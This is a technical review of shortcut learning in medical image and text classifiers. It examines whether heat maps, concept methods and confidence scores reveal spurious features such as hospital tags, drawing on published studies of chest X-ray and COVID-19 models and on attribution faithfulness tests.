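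*UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier assigns to a category with high confidence, then describes in words what they have in common. It does this without the training data or access to the classifier's internals. For "baseball player", the descriptions were mostly about outdoor sports in general, and the classifier confused this category with football. The confidence score does not reveal such problems, because the method searches specifically for images with high scores.

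## Chest X-ray classifiers that fail at other hospitals

A real pneumonia classifier did worse on X-rays from a new hospital system. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested it on images from a third, in Indiana. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above images without it, was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

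### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The internal AUC of 0.931 made the network look better than it was. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Pooling the images raised the AUC because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could rank the pooled images well just by recognising the hospital.

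Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, ignoring the X-ray itself, has an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is this high because about 92% of the pneumonia images in the test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly with a probability of 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. The probability that both come from the same hospital, and therefore tie, is about 0.25. Counting each tie as half gives about 0.86.

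The researchers trained a network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Its heat maps often highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A doctor looking at a heat map of such a widespread cue would see no single suspicious object.

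These heat maps explain the network that recognised hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The evidence that the diagnosis depended on the hospital comes from another experiment, which didn't need AI explanations. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

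| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

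### COVID-19 classifiers

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this flaw. Developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many took their positive examples from new online collections and their negative examples from large collections that predated the pandemic. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a rule that only recognises the source has an AUC of 1.

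In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using a dataset like those in published work. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same sources and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The AUC fell from 0.992 on the first test to 0.76 on the second, according to *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022). An article from the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department at the University of Washington, describes the loss as half of the networks' accuracy. The two accounts are consistent if the AUC is measured from 0.5, the level of guessing, because the margin above 0.5 shrank from 0.49 to 0.26.

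The researchers also trained networks on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region and which they had expected to be less misleading. The performance of these networks dropped about as much on external images as that of the networks trained on the first dataset.

The team then looked for the cause in three ways, which Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes:

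- Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also text, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. They suggested which parts of the image to investigate.
- A generative network altered negative X-rays to look like positive ones and positive X-rays to look like negative ones. The altered images usually fooled the original classifiers, so the changes included features that the classifiers used. Unlike a heat map, a pair of original and altered images shows how a feature has to change.
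- The researchers swapped the written text between a positive and a negative image. The classifiers' output depended on the text, which confirmed by direct test what the heat maps had suggested.

### What external testing found first

The drop in performance on external images had already shown, without any heat maps, that the classifiers were unreliable at other hospitals. But the drop alone did not reveal the cause, which could have been milder cases or different labelling. The explanations and edits pointed to a cause and a remedy, which is that every hospital that contributes images should supply both positive and negative ones. DeGrave and Janizek found that changing the data mattered much more than changing the network's architecture.

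Heat maps could in principle have revealed the problem earlier. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes three COVID-19 classifiers with AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, the public collection that also supplied their training data. Clinicians reviewed 500 heat maps for these test images and found that many highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas typical of COVID-19. One of these heat maps was for a correct prediction with a probability of 0.938, so neither the score nor the outcome indicated a problem. Without heat maps from a sound classifier for comparison, however, it is hard to know how many odd highlights are normal.

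Doctors, who see one patient's heat map at a time, are in a worse position than these reviewers. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many images.

Some shortcuts have no location for a heat map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for them with networks that each respond to one type of cue. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains that cue. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

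External testing can also miss shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Zech and colleagues point out that a shortcut based on common medical practice may work at every hospital and still be useless, because the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Researchers found that shortcut by labelling the drains and comparing the two groups.

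Pedersen and colleagues tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and found a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. The classifier was overconfident on images with and without drains. Some drain labels were wrong, which may have blurred the comparison. Three of the five images they inspected with the label "no drain" contained a drain.

### What the confidence scores would have shown

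The fall in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 doesn't show whether confidence fell too, but Zech and colleagues also plotted calibration. For a calibrated classifier, the observed frequency of pneumonia plotted against the predicted probability has a slope of 1. When they trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, the slope was 0.047, so pneumonia was hardly more common among images with much higher scores. When they trained on NIH images and tested on Mount Sinai images, the slope was 10.4. The large difference in pneumonia prevalence probably accounts for much of this miscalibration.

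Pedrosa and colleagues measured the calibration of a COVID-19 network trained on a mixed collection much like DeGrave's. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Test images | Share with COVID-19 | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixed collection | 2% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 15% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Granada, Spain | 50% | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Vila Nova de Gaia, Portugal | 12% | 0.59 | 0.10 |

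The score was well calibrated on familiar images but badly calibrated elsewhere. Of the three external sites, Granada had the worst calibration, even though the network ranked patients best there. The network may have given almost every new image a COVID-19 probability near zero. It would then miss nearly all the COVID-19 patients with near-total confidence, and its ECE at each site would be close to their share of patients there (0.15, 0.50 and 0.12). The measured values are only slightly lower. If this explanation is right, a doctor would have seen high confidence scores on most of the missed cases.

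Pedrosa and colleagues then retrained the network on 1,256 images from the mixed collection that two radiologists had relabelled according to what they could see. The ECE fell to 0.23 in Granada and 0.06 in Portugal but stayed at 0.13 in Valencia, and the AUC rose somewhat at all three sites. In the examples they show, the highlighted areas of the heat maps also shifted from the heart, collarbones and diaphragm towards the lungs.

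A classifier can also have a low ECE and still make confident errors. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. For pneumothorax, one network, a ResNet, had an ECE of only 0.022 on the new images, but its average confidence on wrong predictions was 0.833. Its Brier score of 0.049 implies that at most about 7% of its predictions were wrong, too few to affect the ECE much.

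Temperature scaling on source data raised the average confidence on these errors to 0.864, because the network had been underconfident on the source images.

The second network, a DenseNet, ranked pneumothorax cases better than the ResNet at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914) but worse on the new images (0.810 against 0.836). The Stanford comparison used only 202 images, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. To look for a reason, Zhang and colleagues examined Grad-CAM maps for the DenseNet's most confident positive predictions. The maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct predictions and in all eight wrong ones.

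Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DenseNet had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in the Stanford images rather than what it looks like. This finding is useful to a developer, although 26 heat maps are weak evidence for it. The heat maps would not have helped a doctor decide which predictions to reject, because they looked alike for right and wrong predictions, highlighting a lung in both cases.

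### Heat maps against confidence at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether heat maps help to find individual errors. They trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from other NIH patients, Stanford patients and patients at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each image, the networks decided whether each of up to 12 findings was present, 303,768 decisions in all.

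The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new sites, but their scores had shifted. With the threshold chosen at NIH, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for this finding at Stanford was still 0.83.

The main test concerned positive predictions, of which 47% to 66% were wrong, depending on the network and site. As a measure of confidence, Chapagai and colleagues used the margin by which the raw output exceeded the threshold. They summarised each heat map by its enrichment:

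E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

An evenly spread heat map has an E of 1. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. If errors came from watermarks and corners, wrong predictions should have had a lower E than correct ones.

The first two rows below give the AUC for ranking the DenseNet's correct positive predictions above its wrong ones. The last row shows how the AUC of an error detector changed when the researchers added enrichment to it. The detector already used the margin and checked whether the network gave similar scores to an image and its mirror image.

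| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The margin predicted errors modestly well at every site. Enrichment did no better than chance at NIH and Stanford. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding it made the detector worse there. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more attribution inside the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the detector had learned to rate such predictions as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, probably largely because the mix of findings differed between the sites, since enrichment was close to chance for most individual findings. For the transformer, adding enrichment changed the result by at most 0.005.

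This is good evidence against using the location of the highlight as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence about the doctor and the watermark. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's positive predictions had an enrichment below 1, so the network seems to have rarely relied mainly on anything outside the chest. If it relied on a drain or habitually favoured the upper right lung, the enrichment would still be high. A doctor could also notice details that a single number leaves out, but the study had no human readers to test this.

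When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with diagnoses from each new site, enrichment did improve the detection of missed findings, by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations of network and external site. It still didn't help with false alarms. The researchers recommend that a hospital with confirmed diagnoses use them to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

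## Tests with spurious features planted by researchers

With real chest X-rays, nobody knows exactly which features a network uses. If its heat maps highlight the lungs, the network may rely on the lungs, or the heat maps may be unfaithful. Researchers can remove this doubt by adding a spurious feature to the training images and checking that the network has learned it. They then know what a good explanation should show.

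Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this approach to test whether explanations reveal a feature that the user doesn't already suspect. They describe an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

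The researchers trained networks for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they altered the training images of one category, such as children who had not yet reached puberty. They pasted in a tag reading "MGH", overlaid two vertical stripes or blurred the background. Viewers can easily overlook the blur, unlike the tag and the stripes.

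A network trained on such images may or may not come to depend on the planted feature. To find out, the researchers took images without the feature that the network assigned to other categories. They added the feature and measured how often the network switched to the altered category c:

spurious score = P( f(x with the feature) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

If the network places 200 hand X-rays in age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag makes it switch 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every category. Networks that rely only partly on a feature fall into neither group, so the tests provide little information about them.

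The spurious score doesn't use an explanation. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto some images and see whether the predictions change. So explanations are most needed for features nobody has thought to test.

### Three measures of an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of spurious and normal networks in three ways:

- Known-feature detection is the similarity between a spurious network's explanation of an image with the feature and an ideal explanation that marks only the feature. It should be high.
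- Cause for concern is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of images without the feature. It represents a user who doesn't know about the feature and has no images that contain it. Despite the name, a high value means that the explanations give this user no reason for concern.
- The false alarm measure is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of images with the feature. If it is high, a normal network can look as though it relies on the feature.

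The researchers measured similarity between heat maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

### What the heat maps revealed

The team tested four gradient methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

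| Method | Detection, tag | Detection, blur | Cause for concern, tag | Cause for concern, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

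The heat maps matched the ideal map fairly well for the tag but poorly for the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at detecting the tag and the worst on the other two measures.

A variant of the false alarm measure compares a normal network's heat map with the ideal map for a network that relies on the spurious feature. On hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 when it didn't. On the dog photographs the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so the heat maps barely helped to tell the networks apart. Plain gradients matched the ideal map better for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). The measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two mostly blank heat maps resemble each other whatever they highlight.

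Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps don't reveal unknown features. Their figures for the tag support this less clearly than one might expect, since by their own standard a cause-for-concern score of 0.37 means the two networks' heat maps were only weakly similar, even on images without the tag. But an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its heat maps with, and the heat maps of two normal networks might differ just as much.

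### Concepts and training examples

The study also tested TCAV, a concept activation method. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal representations of these images from those of other images. The classifier gives a direction in the network's internal space, and TCAV measures how strongly the output for a category responds to a move in that direction.

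For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that matter for judging age, including the finger joints and the wrist. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the networks trained with those spurious features depended on them. TCAV had trouble detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps did.

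When the researchers tested only the medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of spurious and normal networks. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspected spurious feature but doesn't help find one that the user hasn't listed. A related method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

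The last type of explanation ranks the training examples by influence, meaning how much the loss on a test image would change if the network were retrained without that example. For a test image with a tag, the top of a spurious network's list contained more tagged images. An engineer could discover the tag this way only if she happened to choose a tagged test image and noticed what the listed images had in common.

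The list could also mislead her, because explanations for the spurious networks scored higher on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test image's own category. This is probably because all the tagged training images came from one category.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to recommend, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious features. They compared three types of explanation with a control that showed only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

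| Explanation | Not told: normal network | Not told: spurious network | Told: normal network | Told: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the spurious network, whichever explanation they saw. Among warned participants, the median rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only with concept activation.

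In the group without a warning, all three explanations still lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. Ranked training examples lowered the rating of the normal network by the same amount, so they made people more suspicious without helping them tell the networks apart. Heat maps and concept activation produced a one-point gap between the networks in both groups. This is modest evidence that they helped, although a rating of 3 would not stop people from using a defective classifier.

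The control condition did not include confidence scores, so the study can't show what explanations add beyond those scores. Its participants also judged a whole classifier, whereas a doctor has to judge a single prediction.

### Earlier debugging tests

The 2022 study built on *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which had obtained more encouraging results with a large and obvious feature. The researchers placed every bird in a training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the resulting network predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time. All 15 attribution methods tested put weight on the background. The similarity between their heat maps and a reference map based on the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

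The researchers then had 54 people, most of them with some machine learning experience, act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. One classifier had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the predictions gave little sign of this problem. Most participants said the heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the classifier.

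The result depended on the type of heat map. With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for a normal classifier and 1.98 for the defective one that used backgrounds. With plain gradients, the ratings were 3.88 and 2.35. With integrated gradients, they were 2.81 and 3.05, so people slightly preferred the defective classifier.

The researchers also tested out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For small pictures of clothing, they compared the heat maps of a network trained on clothing with those of networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Heat maps made with integrated gradients had a structural similarity of 0.67 to 0.70. A network trained only on digits can thus produce a plausible heat map of a shirt, although it has no category for shirts. A doctor therefore can't count on a heat map to look strange when an X-ray is unlike the training data.

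The numbers behind the heat maps were quite different between the networks. With integrated gradients, the clothing network's ranking of pixels by attribution had a correlation of about zero with the other networks' rankings. A program that reads the numbers might detect a difference that a person looking at the heat maps would miss.

Participants also saw a normal classifier applied to breeds it had not been trained on. They rejected it mainly because its labels were wrong, not because of the heat maps. Checking the labels would not help the doctor, who doesn't know the correct label in advance.

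### Studies in which explanations found the feature

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, obtained better results with other methods. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark area across the lower part of the image. The planted feature appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart and in none of the others. The test images had the same proportions, so the networks seemed to improve as the feature became more common, with an AUC of almost 1 at 100%.

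The researchers measured how much of the planted feature lay within the top 10% of pixels by attribution. They used only images in which the feature changed the prediction, to ensure that the network depended on it. They also checked whether the heat map changed when they added or removed the feature.

SHAP and a network called Attri-Net performed best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could understand. It first produces a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on that map. Because the explanation is part of the calculation, a hospital can't add it to a classifier it has already bought.

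Gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation, for example, highlighted the planted features about as strongly whether or not the network used them. This fits the 2022 results, where it had the highest detection scores but also the most false alarms.

These results don't contradict the finding about unknown features, because Sun and colleagues explained images that contained the feature. A viewer might notice a highlighted tag without having suspected it, as happened with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The cause-for-concern measure covers the harder case, in which the image lacks the feature.

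At the new hospital, the network may wrongly predict pneumonia because of a tag in the X-ray, and a faithful heat map can highlight that tag. The network may also miss pneumonia because the X-ray has no tag, and then the heat map has no tag to highlight. A doctor using the heat map is therefore more likely to catch the network's false positives than its missed cases.

With an explanation of the whole network, a developer doesn't need to pick the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network trained on X-rays after researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images with an enlarged heart. The network's general picture of that condition clearly showed the text, so a developer could have read it there without knowing what to look for. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which often occurs together with an enlarged heart, although the researchers had not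 planted the text for that condition.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that explanations contain information about spurious features that people can't see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their explanations and tested it on networks it had not seen.

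Given heat maps from integrated gradients, this classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images from unrelated categories that lacked the feature, where people could see nothing suspicious. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on the same feature, so the feature was unknown only in the sense that some of the images lacked it. A hospital would not have a similar collection of defective networks for a classifier to learn from.

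Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the three measures. In their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three, and only the accuracy of their own classifier, at 51%, showed that these heat maps were useless. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the two teams probably calculated the similarity index differently. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one study than to rely on the absolute values.

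Clustering heat maps, the approach that found the copyright tag in the horse photographs, does not require researchers to suspect a particular feature or to have a collection of defective networks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on datasets with very strong planted correlations. It performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) proposes searching a network's weights instead, which requires no images that break the pattern.

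### Why false alarms matter as much as detections

A highlighted tag is evidence of a defect only if heat maps highlight tags more often when the network relies on them. Suppose one network in ten relies on a tag, and heat maps flag 80% of these networks. If they also flag 40% of the others, 100 networks will produce 8 correct flags and 36 false ones, so a flagged network has only an 18% chance of being defective. If they still flag 80% of the defective networks but only 10% of the others, there are 9 false flags and the chance rises to 47%.

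After a missed detection, the doctor is about as well off as with the confidence score alone, unless a normal-looking heat map adds false reassurance. A false alarm can lead the doctor to give up a correct prediction. Enough false alarms can make the explanation value negative, as in the earlier two-model example, where obeying the weaker explanation was worse than deciding alone.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can't guarantee a useful balance between detections and false alarms. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline and that treat separate features separately. SHAP and integrated gradients are examples. Suppose a user applies some rule to an attribution to decide whether a network responds to changes in a watermark. Sensitivity is the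 rule's guaranteed rate of flagging networks that respond, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of clearing networks that don't. For sufficiently flexible networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. A rule that flags every responsive network at least 80% of the time must also flag some unresponsive network at least 80% of the time.

Suppose a watermark's strength ranges from 0 (absent) to 1, with 0 as the baseline. One network's output rises by 0.4 as the strength goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Another's stays flat up to 0.5, then rises by 0.4. For an image with a watermark of strength 1, the watermark's attribution is 0.4 for both networks, so no rule based on the attribution alone can tell them apart. But only the second network's output changes if the watermark fades slightly.

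The theorem concerns the worst case and changes to the watermark that stop short of the baseline. In this example, removing the watermark completely would lower both outputs by 0.4, exactly as the attributions indicate, and the effect of complete removal is closer to what the doctor wants to know. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on both tabular data and images. Their image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, which probably made the task harder than detecting a whole tag.

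They recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and recording how the output responds. The spurious score works this way, but the user has to know which feature to change.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes suspicious patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

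The last step guards against false alarms. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but this alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. The edits confirmed that one classifier, BERT, used nine of ten patterns associated with a label, and that another, RoBERTa, used six. In a test on film reviews, the method again found patterns associated with the labels, but the edits showed that the classifiers used none of them.

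## Whether feature attributions stay faithful on shifted inputs

A hospital can't run a planted-feature test on a network it has bought, because it doesn't know which features the network uses. The usual substitute is to delete the words or pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the network's confidence falls. If the network relied on them, its confidence should fall a lot.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran this kind of test on text classifiers, using both the type of text found in the training data and other types. They expected attributions to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, just as predictions become less accurate.

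### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let p(ŷ|x) be the confidence score for the predicted label ŷ of a text x. R is the set of words with the highest attributions, and x∖R is the text with those words masked. The two measures are

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|R))

Comp(R) = max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x∖R))

Sufficiency is high if the selected words alone keep the confidence up, and comprehensiveness is high if the confidence falls without them. Chrysostomou and Aletras then put both on a common scale, using the sufficiency of a blank input, Suff(0):

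NormSuff = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

NormComp = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

The denominator is the fall in confidence when the classifier gets no words at all. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.80 with only the top words, 0.70 without them and 0.50 with a blank input. Sufficiency before normalisation is one minus the fall in confidence, so it is 0.90 for the top words and 0.60 for the blank input. The normalised sufficiency is then (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75, and the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The published scores average the results for the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

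### Higher scores outside the training domain

The study used six sets of reviews in two groups of three. The first group contains sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of restaurants and other businesses (Yelp). The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, a standard language model, on each set and tested it on all three sets in its group.

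They compared five attribution methods with a baseline that ranks words at random. Two methods use attention, the weights that the model gives to words when it combines them. One uses these weights directly, and the other, scaled attention, multiplies them by their gradients. The other three are integrated gradients, the input multiplied by its gradient, and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a blank input. The table shows some of the comprehensiveness scores.

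| Training set | Test set | Random | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments | Digital music | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

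For the model trained on Yelp, every method scored higher on film reviews than on Yelp reviews. Taken at face value, this means the explanations were more faithful on the film reviews. However, the model's F1 score fell from 96.9 on Yelp to 86.8 on SST and 88.6 on IMDB. Its confidence scores also became less reliable, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 2.2% to 8.5% and 7.9%.

Chrysostomou and Aletras call this misleading because the random attributions improved too. DeepLift's lead over them was 0.04 on all three sets, so its higher scores on film reviews don't show that it was more faithful there. Scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but its lead over random attributions fell from 0.09 to 0.04. When the model trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random attributions had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, and four of the five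 real methods scored between 0.22 and 0.29.

The researchers therefore recommend judging a method by its lead over random attributions. Scaled attention held up well by that standard, with an average lead in comprehensiveness of 0.21 on the training domains and 0.23 on the others. DeepLift's lead was only 0.02 on the training domains and 0.01 on the others, so most of its weakness was there before any shift.

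A faithful attribution can look odd on unfamiliar text. One film review in the study reads "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior". The models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the one trained on Yelp mostly used "behavior", which Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more relevant to restaurants. If the Yelp model's attribution is faithful, it gives a reader a good reason to doubt that model's prediction.

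### Classifiers that see only the selected words

Some classifiers don't need a deletion test because one part of the model selects words and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation and include everything the second part used, but they don't show why the first part chose them.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs on new domains. HardKuma, which trains both parts together, did about as well as an ordinary classifier of the same type in 9 of 12 tests. FRESH, which selects words by their attributions, did so in 5 of 12 with its better attribution methods.

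However, FRESH's calibration could be much worse. When it used scaled attention and was trained on Yelp, its ECE on SST was 33.5%, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary classifier, and its F1 score was 59.3, compared with 86.8. A user would know which words the prediction came from, but the prediction would be less accurate and its confidence score far less reliable.

### Deleting features creates unfamiliar inputs

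Random attributions can score well on deletion tests because deleting features also makes the input out-of-distribution (OOD), as when half the words in a review are masked or grey patches cover parts of an X-ray. The classifier's confidence may then fall because the deleted features were evidence for its prediction or because its training data contained no such inputs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the effect of removing information from the effect of shifting the inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A network trained on normal photographs, which had been 76.7% accurate, was right on only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network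 failed mainly because the altered photographs differed from its training data.

Testing an explanation by deleting features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deleted the useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking, yet accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

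The remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image, trains a new network and measures the loss of accuracy. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy heat maps, did much better.

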